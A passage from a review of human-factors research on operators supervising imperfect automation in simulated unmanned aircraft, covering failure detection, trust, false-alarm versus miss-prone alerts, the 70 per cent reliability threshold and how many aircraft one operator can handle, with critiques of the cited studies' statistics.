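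Sibley and colleagues also recorded where participants looked. In the two minutes centred on the false alarm, people who detected it moved their eyes in a more complex pattern than those who did not. Participants who detected the failures also looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often. Thorough scanning may have led to detection, but one of the two minutes came after the false alarm began, and people who notice something odd will start looking around. Eye movements in the minute before the false alarm would be better evidence that scanning was the cause.

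### Three displays of unequal reliability

Automation on an aircraft is rarely equally good at everything, so an operator with limited attention should give more of it to the weaker parts. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested whether people do this. Ninety-six participants monitored three automated displays at once, which were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. Each participant worked under both low and high workload.

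The least reliable display was wrong six times as often as the most reliable one, yet participants divided their gaze about equally among all three throughout the experiment. They detected failures at about the same rate on each display, but at a lower rate when the workload was high. As in the near-perfect study, misses were harder to catch than false alarms. Participants failed to detect about two and a half times as many misses as false alarms.

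Foroughi and colleagues take the equal division of attention as evidence of system-wide trust, in which people judge several separate aids as one. Such trust would produce equal looking, but so might a habit of scanning the screen in order, or participants not having worked out which display was least reliable. To tell a display that is right 85 per cent of the time from one that is right 95 per cent, a person must check many cases and remember which display made each error, while also doing the other tasks.

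The level of reliability made little difference to detection in the 2019 experiment, just as the two constant levels had produced equally poor detection in 1993. The results were similar even though the earlier experiment gave each participant a single automated task and the later one gave each participant all three displays. Together they cast doubt on any simple rule that people watch automation less because it is more reliable. How busy people were had a clearer effect in both experiments.

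### More failures, and more tasks failing together

Those experiments varied how often automation was wrong about single events. The February 2025 experiment at Beijing Jiaotong University switched whole functions off. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, twenty students did the tracking task of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery by hand while automation ran the other three. The failures varied in two ways, each with three levels:

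- Frequency was the number of one-minute failures in a six-minute trial: one, two or three.
- Intensity was the number of automated tasks that stopped together. System monitoring failed alone at level 1, communications failed with it at level 2, and resource management joined them at level 3.

Crossing the two factors gives nine kinds of trial, and a tenth kind had no failures. Each student did all ten in random order, after practising all the tasks by hand for 30 to 45 minutes and then spending five minutes with the automation working properly. The failures ranged from one task losing its automation for one minute to all three automated tasks losing it for half the trial.

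More failure led to higher workload ratings, worse tracking and lower trust. The table gives the size of each effect as Kendall's W, which is 0 when participants' scores rank the conditions in unrelated orders and 1 when they all rank them in the same order. The last three columns show whether neighbouring levels differed by more than chance would explain.

| Measure | What increased | Kendall's W | No failure to level 1 | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 3 |
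|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Frequency | 0.27 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Workload | Intensity | 0.28 | No | Yes | No |
| Tracking error | Frequency | 0.40 | No | Yes | No |
| Tracking error | Intensity | 0.27 | No | No | No |
| Trust | Frequency | 0.30 | Yes | No | No |
| Trust | Intensity | 0.51 | No | Yes | No |

Tracking error and intensity did not differ between neighbouring levels, but they did between levels further apart. The students tracked worse when two or three tasks failed than when none did, and worse when three failed than when one did.

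Frequency had a larger effect on tracking than intensity did. The Beijing researchers attribute this to interruption. Each failure forces the student to switch from steering to another task and back, and switching often seems to impair performance more than having several things to do at once. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test whether the two effects differed. They also analysed frequency and intensity separately, and report no test of whether a third failure does more harm when three tasks fail than when one does.

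Eye tracking showed that the students looked mainly at the tracking and resource management tasks during normal operation. When automation failed, they shifted some of their attention from tracking to system monitoring and communications. The largest change was in looking at the communications panel, with a W of 0.53 for intensity and 0.37 for frequency. The effect on time spent looking at the tracking task was much smaller, at 0.14 and 0.19. The students had to keep steering throughout, which limited how much they could look away.

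### The plateau after a moderate failure

In most rows of the table, the step from level 2 to level 3 made no detectable difference. The Beijing researchers call this a plateau and suggest that trust may already have fallen about as low as it would go after a moderate failure. For frequency, trust levelled off even earlier. A single one-minute failure lowered it, and a second and third did not detectably lower it further. For intensity, trust dropped only when communications failed as well as system monitoring.

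A modest difference can easily go undetected with twenty participants, so the plateau may be partly due to the sample size. Carry-over between trials could also contribute to it. A student who has just lost three automated tasks for half a trial may still be thinking of that when rating a trial in which one task failed for a minute. Random ordering prevents carry-over from favouring any one condition, but carry-over still makes the differences between conditions harder to see.

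The discussion of the results also contradicts the results. The researchers first state that failures at the third level of intensity were significantly more burdensome than those at the other levels, and they attribute the burden to the decisions that resource management requires. But the pairwise tests show no significant difference in workload between the second and third levels. Workload rose at the second level, when communications failed. The researchers say this later in the same discussion, explaining that a communications failure holds a person's attention for some time and that adding resource management made workload no worse. The tests support the later explanation, so a designer who relied on the first would wrongly protect resource management instead of communications.

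The researchers also describe a smooth, linear rise in workload with the number of failures, but their list of significant differences, as printed, does not support this. It includes the differences between one failure and two, and between two and three, but not between one and three. If workload had risen with each extra failure, the gap between one and three would have been the widest. Either workload fell in the trials with three failures, or the list contains an error.

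A more general difficulty is that failure and manual work increased together. When automated system monitoring fails, a student must handle five or six lights and gauges a minute. Losing automated communications adds about three spoken messages a minute, half of which need a reply. Anyone would steer less accurately and report a higher workload with these extra tasks, even if the automation had stopped on schedule and with full warning. To find out how much the failure itself contributes, an experimenter could compare it with a planned handover of the same tasks for the same minute. Any further loss of accuracy or rise in workload in the unplanned case would be due to surprise, diagnosis or lost trust. Without that comparison, the experiment mostly measures how much the automation had been helping.

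### The null result for situation awareness

Neither frequency nor intensity had a significant effect on situation awareness. The Beijing researchers suggest this is because the tasks in the battery are short, random and unrelated, so there is little developing situation to lose track of.

The timing of the single freeze for questions may also matter. In a trial with one failure, the automation worked for five minutes out of six, so most of the freezes probably came during normal operation. Frequency and intensity were each estimated to account for about 7 per cent of the variance in scores, once differences between people are set aside. Effects of that size are not especially small, but they could be real and still go undetected with twenty people. The result is therefore weak evidence that failures leave situation awareness intact.

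### Whether loss of trust adds to workload

The Beijing researchers make a stronger claim about how failure increases workload. They argue that failure lowers trust and that lower trust then raises workload. Their evidence comes from a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into two parts. The indirect part runs through an intermediate variable, here trust, and the direct part is whatever remains:

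total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

The indirect effect is the estimate of how much failure changes trust, multiplied by the estimate of how much workload changes with trust when the amount of failure stays the same. The total effect on workload and the indirect effect through trust were significant for both intensity and frequency. The direct effect was not significant for either (*p* = 0.168 for intensity and 0.442 for frequency). The researchers conclude that designers could reduce workload during failures by increasing operators' trust.

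The analysis does not establish this, because the students rated both workload and trust after each trial. The numbers would look much the same if a hard trial had made them think worse of the automation. An invented example shows how. Suppose that each additional failed task raises workload by 10 points and that trust has no influence on workload at all. People who have had a hard time do, however, mark the automation down, by half a point of trust for each point of workload. Suppose too that workload varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10 points for other reasons, and trust ratings with a standard deviation of 5. A mediation analysis would then give these results:

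| Quantity | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of one more failed task on workload | 10 | 10 |
| Direct effect | 5 | 10 |
| Indirect effect through trust | 5 | 0 |

Trust appears to mediate half the effect, although it mediates none of it. The trust ratings partly reflect how hard the trial was, so the analysis attributes to trust some of what is due to workload. The more closely the ratings follow workload, the more of the effect the analysis attributes to trust, and if they followed it perfectly, the direct effect would disappear. The reverse explanation could therefore produce non-significant direct effects like those in the Beijing data.

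The reverse explanation, that load affects trust rather than trust affecting load, has some independent support. The Beijing researchers cite an experiment by Karpinsky in which people using the same task battery trusted the automation less when the task load was high. They also cite work by Sato in which trust rose under high load when the task involved risk, so high load does not always lower trust.

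A better test would change trust while keeping the failures the same. Experimenters could tell half the participants that engineers had just overhauled the automation, then give everyone the same trials. If the reassured group reported less workload, that would support the Beijing explanation. The practical advice would still be doubtful, because automation that stops for up to half of a trial warrants little trust, and persuading operators to trust it more could make their trust less well calibrated.

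### Aviators who chose when to use automation

Ranes and colleagues, at a US Army laboratory, let participants decide when to use automation, whereas in the Beijing experiment it switched on and off on a schedule. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,190 flight hours, completed four trials of roughly five minutes each on the Army's version of the task battery. When a participant's performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested handing that task to the automation. The automation was 70 per cent accurate in two of the trials and 90 per cent accurate in the other two.

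Aviators who used automation more performed better, but they did not report lower workload. A 10 per cent increase in use was associated with a 1.06-point increase in task score. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the tasks they had handed over, so they still had to supervise them. The researchers recorded eye movements that might test this idea, but did not analyse them for the report.

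This appears to conflict with the Beijing result, in which losing automation raised workload. The results probably differ because of who controlled the automation. The Beijing team took it away at times unrelated to how busy the student was, so workload before the failure could not have caused the loss. An aviator who can choose is likely to turn automation on when the work gets difficult, which makes any relief it provides hard to see in the workload ratings. The same pattern appears in the responses to prompts, where aviators' average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. This does not mean that following prompts made them busier.

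Reliability had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability were good enough for someone doing four tasks. Even the lower level was close to the threshold below which, according to Wickens and Dixon (2007), an aid is worse than none. Five minutes is also a short time to learn whether software is wrong three times in ten or once in ten.

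The kind of task did affect use of the automation. Each task had 68 opportunities for automation, one for each aviator in each trial. On their own initiative, the aviators handed over resource management on 59 of them and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. The first two tasks need continual adjustment, while the other two need a response only when something happens. Automation also tended to stay on longer when aviators had turned it on unprompted than when they had followed a prompt.

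### The gap between stated trust and behaviour

Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology in general also gave the automation higher trust ratings after the trials, but this relationship was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). Neither measure of trust predicted how much they used the automation, either on their own initiative or after a prompt. The report calls this a belief-behaviour gap and recommends that researchers measure what operators do as well as what they say.

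The advice is sensible, but the gap is less certain than its name implies. With a sample of 17, a correlation between two person-level measures has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between an aviator's general trust and use of automation could easily have gone undetected. The situation also gave trust little opportunity to affect behaviour. Participants had four tasks to manage and only a score at stake, so handing one task to software that was right at least 70 per cent of the time may have been the obvious choice, even for someone who didn't think much of it. Trust could have more influence where an error would destroy an aircraft.

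The result also bears on the Beijing mediation analysis. If a trust rating taken after the trial does not predict how people use the automation, it may largely reflect how the trial went. The near-perfect study supports this reading, since its participants' trust rose or fell depending on whether they had noticed a failure. A change in rated trust is therefore poor evidence that an operator will check the automation more or less often, though an operator's opinion may still affect which systems they ask for or what they tell a new colleague.

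### Students, short trials and frequent failures

The participants in the Beijing experiment were industrial engineering students with less than an hour's practice on the task battery. Replacing them with professionals might change the results less than expected, because neither age nor flight hours predicted the task score among the Army aviators. This suggests that the tasks require little piloting knowledge. Students are therefore reasonable participants for experiments on dividing attention among simple tasks.

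The number of failures is a more serious limitation. Over ten trials, each Beijing student experienced 18 periods of failure in an hour of work, after just five minutes with working automation. By the third or fourth trial, any student would have expected the automation to stop. The experiment therefore measures how people cope with automation they know is unreliable. It has little bearing on an operator whose system has worked for months, and each participant could experience a first failure only once. Sibley and colleagues come closer to that operator's situation with two errors in 40 minutes, though that is still a rate of three an hour.

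Frequent failures probably make laboratory participants more watchful than operators would be, while low stakes make them less watchful. A student who overlooks a gauge loses a few points, so neglecting it in favour of the tracking task may be a good decision, whereas an operator who did the same could lose the aircraft. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other, so the finding that about a third of people caught a miss cannot serve as an estimate for a real control station. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because the stakes and the failure rate are usually the same on both sides. People caught fewer failures when they had other tasks, and fewer misses than false alarms, and there is no obvious reason why either difference should disappear outside the laboratory.

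## Simulated flights with imperfect alerts: false alarms and misses

An alert on an unmanned aircraft can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to sound during a real fault (a miss). Either error may change how an operator behaves for the rest of the flight. An operator who has heard several false alarms may respond late to a true one, and an operator who has found a fault that the software missed may keep watching gauges that the software was meant to monitor. Researchers, many of them at the University of Illinois, have tested these effects by giving some groups alerts prone to false alarms and other groups alerts prone to misses.

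### Setting the alert threshold

Alerting software compares a reading, such as engine temperature, with a threshold. Readings fluctuate, so a healthy engine sometimes runs hot and a failing one can look normal for a while. A lower threshold misses fewer failing engines but sets off more false alarms for healthy ones, and a higher threshold does the opposite. Only better sensors or better software can reduce both errors. Designers generally choose a low threshold and accept many more false alarms than misses, according to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005). This is understandable, since a missed engine fault can destroy the aircraft, while a false alarm takes up some of the operator's time.

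When faults are rare, though, most alerts can be false even if the software is good. Suppose a fault is present in 1 per cent of monitoring intervals. The software detects 95 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of healthy intervals. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is true:

P(fault given alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 0.16.

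Only about 16 per cent of the alerts are true, a percentage called the positive predictive value. Healthy intervals are 99 times as common as faulty ones, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The negative predictive value, the percentage of silent intervals that are healthy, is over 99.9 per cent here.

The table shows what happens over 10,000 intervals, 100 of them faulty, if the designer moves the threshold. It assumes that healthy and faulty readings follow bell curves of equal width.

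| Threshold | Faults detected | Faults missed | False alarms | Alerts that are true | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% | 90.1% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 95.0% |
| High | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% | 98.8% |

The high threshold gives the highest reliability but also the most misses. An alert that never sounded would be right 99 per cent of the time and would miss every fault. Reliability is therefore a poor guide to an alert's usefulness unless one also knows how common faults are and which errors the alert makes.

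Experimenters can't easily reproduce such rare faults, because a participant might go a whole session without encountering one. Schuler (2024) points out in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that hazards are usually more frequent in the laboratory than in the real world. Most alerts in the simulated flights were true, even those from aids that researchers had made prone to false alarms.

### The reliance-compliance model

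The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Joachim Meyer, whose 2001 model links each to a different error. False alarms should reduce compliance, so that operators respond slowly to alerts or ignore them. Misses should reduce reliance, so that operators check the gauges more often and do worse at their other tasks. If the two are fully independent, false alarms will not change what operators do when no alert sounds, and misses will not slow their response to alerts.

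Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the model in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and watching its system gauges. An aid sounded an alarm when it detected a system failure. According to Schuler, there were ten system failures, to which the researchers added either five false alarms or five misses. Other participants had a perfect aid or none.

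With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent". In *Separation Management*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) later compared these aids with having no aid. The less reliable aids made performance worse on every measure, by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. An aid that was right 80 per cent of the time made little detectable difference.

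The independence of reliance and compliance was less clear than this conclusion implies. Dixon and Wickens, writing with Jason McCarley, later described the same data as showing that misses affected only reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. The measures of the other tasks had been too insensitive to settle the matter. The researchers also had not recorded where participants were looking, so they had to infer from task scores whether people were checking the gauges.

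### Where pilots looked

The 2005 study by Wickens and Dixon, with Juliana Goh and Ben Hammer, added eye tracking to a similar simulation. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one practice leg and nine experimental legs. A message gave the coordinates of a target and a question about it, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. The pilot flew there, circled, operated the camera and reported the answer. Along the way, the pilot also looked for small camouflaged targets and watched the gauges for system failures. There were ten failures in all, each lasting thirty seconds. If the pilot did not report a failure in that time, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded, so pilots learned of every failure they missed.

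Wickens and colleagues compared four groups of pilots. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers rated both imperfect aids as 60 per cent reliable. They told pilots whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect, but not how often to expect it.

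Some failures occurred during simple flying (low workload) and others while the pilot was inspecting a target (high workload). At low workload every group detected every failure, and all three aids made responses faster. Pilots took 7.2 seconds without an aid and between 2.2 and 3.4 seconds with one. At high workload the imperfect aids were worse than none:

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
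|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on the camera image, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

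The best evidence on compliance is how long pilots took to first look at the gauges. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked within about four seconds of an alert, as fast as those with the perfect aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, nearly as long as pilots who had no alert, even though nine of that aid's twelve alerts were true. If pilots respond this slowly to an alert that is right three times in four, their response to one that is right one time in six could be much worse.

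The share of their gaze that pilots gave to the gauges indicates how much they relied on the aid. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more than three times as much of their gaze on the gauges as those with the perfect aid, and more than those with no aid, but the extra looking did not help them detect failures. Gaze shares were measured only in quiet periods, so perhaps these pilots checked the gauges when they had time and stopped when they had to attend to a target. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges about as much as pilots without an aid, although it missed only one failure in ten. This is hard to explain if false alarms affect only compliance. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made pilots suspicious of the system in general.

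All the groups maintained their performance on the most important task, as the accuracy of their flying and their reports on the main targets hardly varied with the aid. Performance suffered on monitoring the gauges and, less certainly, on searching for camouflaged targets.

Several of these results are fragile. The degrees of freedom imply that some analyses included only about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight in each group. Each pilot experienced ten failures, divided between low and high workload, so the figures of 42 and 58 per cent are based on few events. The difference between them was just significant (*p* = 0.04). The aid had no significant effect on finding camouflaged targets (*p* = 0.10), and the difference in gaze on the camera image between the two imperfect aids narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06), even with a one-sided test. In the table, pilots with the perfect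 aid looked at the image more than pilots with no aid but found fewer targets, so gaze is an uncertain guide to performance. The gaze shares also add up to between 104 and 111 per cent.

Wickens and colleagues subtract the delay before the first look from the response time to estimate that pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent 7.5 extra seconds checking the raw data after first looking at it. This estimate is doubtful. Pilots without an aid first looked at 19 seconds on average but responded at 11.5, and they can hardly have responded before they looked. The two averages probably cover different sets of failures.

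### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people far more errors to react to. Instead of flying a simulated mission, 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To recognise a failure, they had to work out the gauge's current value and compare it with a target value and a permitted range that changed every thirty seconds. Each student did 80 trials, half of which included a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid detected all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but detected only 8 of the 40 failures.

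The effects of misses matched Meyer's model. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked less accurately than those with a perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge. Misses did not reduce their compliance. When the aid sounded, they agreed with it every time and responded in 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid.

False alarms damaged both kinds of dependence. After a true alert, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, almost twice as long as students with no aid took to respond to a failure. They also tracked badly before any alert sounded, with an average tracking error of 243, against 182 with the miss-prone aid, although this difference could have been due to chance. The report gives errors of 98 with no aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but it also describes the perfect aid as an improvement, so it has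 probably swapped these two figures. Either way, students with false alarms tracked much worse than those with a perfect aid, even though the gauge was always normal when their aid was silent.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent sounds may disrupt tracking because they seize attention. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, and may persuade people that the aid is bad at everything. Or students may have been looking at the gauge in advance, to be ready for the next alert. The researchers doubt this last explanation because preparation should have made responses faster, but responses were slower.

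However, students had a good reason to read the gauge early even if they trusted the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and judging an alert took some arithmetic. Students may well have read the gauge early to prepare for an alert they expected. The perfect aid sounded on only half the trials, so its users had less reason to do so. The experiment shows that a very frequent alarm hurts other work, but it is weaker evidence that false alarms make people distrust silence.

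Results from other experiments differ on which error is worse. Schuler's review includes two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in which student pilots tracked a target while an aid warned of traffic conflicts. The pilots did better when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people changed their behaviour sharply after small changes in how often silence correctly meant there was no problem, but not after similar changes in how often alerts were correct.

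Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how easily people could check an alert. Schuler describes four further chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014). When participants had no access to the raw data, many ignored alerts that were usually false. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took some effort. They began ignoring alerts again when the other task became more demanding. This matches the Illinois flights, where the false-alarm-prone aid caused problems only while pilots were busy with a target.

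Schuler also pooled data from published experiments. People were more likely to act on an alert without checking when more of the alerts were true, and more likely to accept silence without checking when silence was more often right. As accuracy rose, checking seemed to decline more steeply for silence than for alerts, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Overall, people respond to errors roughly as Meyer expected.

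### Equally noticeable errors

If false alarms spread more distrust than misses because they are easier to notice, making misses just as noticeable should remove the difference. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this by making the two errors equally noticeable to 68 people who monitored a simulated drone with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani's presentation of the same research, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, lists four versions of the aid. One was always right, and the other three were right 70 per cent of the time, with mixed errors, mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

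Aids prone to false alarms and aids prone to misses lowered trust by similar amounts, both on the standard trust checklist and on a second questionnaire that separates three bases of trust. Trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. The type of error affected behaviour much more than trust. People followed alerts more often if the aid was prone to misses, and accepted the aid's silence more often if it was prone to false alarms. Jackson and colleagues measured compliance and reliance as agreement with the aid, so their reliance score does not show whether someone looked at the raw data before agreeing.

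These results favour the salience explanation for the wider damage that false alarms did in Illinois, but they do not prove it. The experiment used a different task and had no condition in which false alarms stood out more. A direct test would need both versions, run with the same aid and the same other work.

The equal loss of trust also shows a limit of trust questionnaires. Two operators can give the same score even though one ignores alerts and the other keeps checking gauges when there is no alert, so a supervisor who knew only the score could not tell which problem to correct. Yamani reports that trust statistically explained some of the effect of errors on compliance but none of the effect on reliance. Perhaps people decide whether to check a silent system more from the errors they have seen than from their general trust in it. However, the Beijing experiment used the same statistical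 method, which has difficulty separating a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Yamani also concedes that an error rate of about 30 per cent is unrealistically high.

### The 70 per cent estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid has to be before it is better than none. They analysed 35 comparisons between people using an imperfect aid and people doing the task unaided. Schuler says these came from 20 studies, while Rein and colleagues say 16. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a score of 2 or −2 in a few cases. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77 per cent), below which an aid was more likely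 to worsen performance than improve it.

Scoring by significance loses information. A large effect in a small experiment may score 0, while a trivial effect in a large one scores 1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. They dropped studies without a proper comparison and added three others, which gave 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

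effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65. This is close to the original estimate, but the interval now ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect size.

A more serious weakness is that negative effects came from just two of the 12 studies: the 2006 experiments by Dixon and Wickens, and the tracking experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, published in 2007. In the other ten, no aid made performance worse than having none, so their data contain no crossing point. The threshold therefore depends heavily on one research group and on people who were doing several tasks at once. When people had only a visual search task to do, an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations.

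A single threshold is even harder to defend because the effect of the aids in the 2005 flights depended on workload. The same 60 per cent reliable aids sped up responses when pilots had little to do but harmed detection when they were busy. An operator with spare time can check a doubtful alert and use it as a reminder, whereas a busy one must either leave the other task to check it or assume it is false.

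An aid's measured reliability also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The software's reliability was above their interval when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs for which it had rightly given no warning, and below it when they counted none of these pairs. They tried the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of alerts that were true instead, but none was reliably related to whether an aid helped.

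The estimate is still useful as a warning that a poor aid can be worse than none for someone with other work to do. But it is not enough to certify an alerting system that is right 75 per cent of the time, or even 95 per cent of the time if five in six of its alerts are false.

### Trained operators and a less accurate aid

In a study closer to real operations, the US Army tried to change trained operators' trust in an aid by varying its accuracy (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*). The study recruited 22 soldiers qualified on the Gray Eagle or Shadow, two of the Army's larger unmanned aircraft. Each soldier flew a one-hour mission in the Army's own training simulator, operating the camera and searching a crowded civilian area for an important target. They also had to confirm or reject alerts for armoured personnel carriers from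 a new target-identification aid. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half the soldiers and 70 per cent accurate for the other half, and its errors were false alarms.

The difference in accuracy had no detectable effect on either of two trust questionnaires. Wilson and colleagues had expected a difference of about one standard deviation and found less than a fifth of that. The pandemic had cut recruitment from a planned 34 soldiers to 22, but the full sample would hardly have helped, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes several hundred people in each group.

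The soldiers with the more accurate aid did rate it as more consistent, and were more willing to say they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. But each result came from a single question among many, and the tests were one-sided. Accuracy may have had no further effect because the soldiers had orders to verify every alert. An operator who must look at the picture anyway loses little from a few more false alarms, and the main search did not depend on the aid. Ranes and colleagues also compared 70 with 90 per cent accuracy and found no effect on how much Army aviators used their automation.

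Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired operators find it a burden to supervise an aid and so become more sensitive to its errors. The soldiers in their study took part in the evening, after more than twelve hours on duty. Among the most tired, trust was 5.02 points higher with the accurate aid than with the inaccurate one, compared with 1.38 points for the moderately tired and 0.41 for the least tired. The idea is interesting, but the analysis divides 22 people among six combinations of accuracy and fatigue, an average of fewer than four in each. The definitions of the fatigue groups, as printed, also leave out scores between 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The finding needs to be tested in a new experiment with enough people before it is used to change duty rosters.

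### Alarms that pilots could hear

An accurate alert helps only if the operator notices it, and an operator on the ground often has only a screen. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) tested whether adding sound would help. At an FAA laboratory, 32 people supervised a simulated unmanned aircraft over a 60-mile route for about 40 minutes. Half were pilots of conventional aircraft, with between 73 and 3,000 flight hours, and half had never flown an aircraft. Some entered each change of heading and altitude with a mouse, while others supervised automation that followed the route. All of them faced two kinds of failure, loss of engine power and loss of heading control, and only had to press the matching recovery button.

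The failed reading turned red in every condition. Half the participants also heard a beeping alarm and, throughout the flight, the sound of the engine. All of them responded to the engine failure within five seconds, while a quarter of those without sound did not (*p* = 0.033). Participants heard both sounds or neither, so either could have produced the benefit. Those without sound also generally judged the same display to be more complex.

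Sound did not improve the response to heading failures, and it may have discouraged pilots from acting early. When heading control failed, the aircraft drifted off its commanded heading, and the warning appeared only once the difference reached 10 degrees. Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the drift and pressed the recovery button before the warning. None of the eight pilots with sound did, nor did any of the non-pilots. Williams observed that some participants had clearly noticed the problem, because they moved the cursor over the button and then waited for the warning.

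The waiting resembles reliance in Meyer's sense, except that these pilots had already seen the raw data and still waited for the alert to confirm it. On a real aircraft the delay could matter, because a fault begins before the reading crosses the threshold that triggers the alert. But only three pilots showed the effect. The instructions had also described the warning as the sign of a heading failure, so waiting for it was a reasonable way to follow them.

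Contrary to Williams's prediction, people whose aircraft followed the route automatically did not grow complacent or respond more slowly, although they reported less time pressure. The test was mild, with four failures in 40 minutes and a one-click recovery. One pilot missed nearby traffic, but that pilot was steering by mouse and had zoomed the map in to one mile to stay exactly on course.

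## Simulations of one operator supervising several aircraft

In most of the simulated flights described so far, each person had one aircraft. The Predator and the Shadow, two US military types, each need a crew of two. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes efforts to have one operator supervise several aircraft instead. An automation failure on one aircraft is then harder to handle, because the others still need attention.

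### What limits the number of aircraft

An operator with several aircraft attends to them in turn. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define two times that matter here. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably without the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it, on average, to bring its performance back up. The largest number of vehicles that one person can control effectively is the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, start from a simple formula for it, which researchers first used for robots on the ground:

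fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

If an aircraft can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is (4 + 1) ÷ 1 = 5. An operator supervising five such aircraft is always busy, because the first needs attention again as soon as the operator has spent a minute on each of the other four.

The formula assumes that the operator moves from one aircraft to the next instantly. In practice, people need time to choose an aircraft and work out what it is doing, which Crandall and colleagues call switching time. If switching takes 15 seconds, each visit lasts 75 seconds and the fan-out drops to 4.2, so the operator can manage only four aircraft.

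Cummings and Mitchell identify three reasons aircraft wait for an operator's help: the operator needs time to reorient and deal with each aircraft, a queue forms when several need help together, and the operator may lose situation awareness and not realise that an aircraft needs help. When they included these waits in a simulation of several independent aircraft, the predicted capacity dropped by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Letting the automation act unless the operator vetoed it should have removed most of the queue, but capacity still dropped by 36 per cent. For the five aircraft in the example, a 36 per cent cut leaves three and a 67 per cent cut leaves one or two.

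### How one failure lengthens the queue

*Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, in the trade publication Mobility Engineering, describes supervision as a queue in which tasks are the customers and the operator is one of the servers. In a hypothetical example, the operator visits the aircraft at even intervals until the automation on one fails just as its turn comes, and that visit takes four minutes instead of one.

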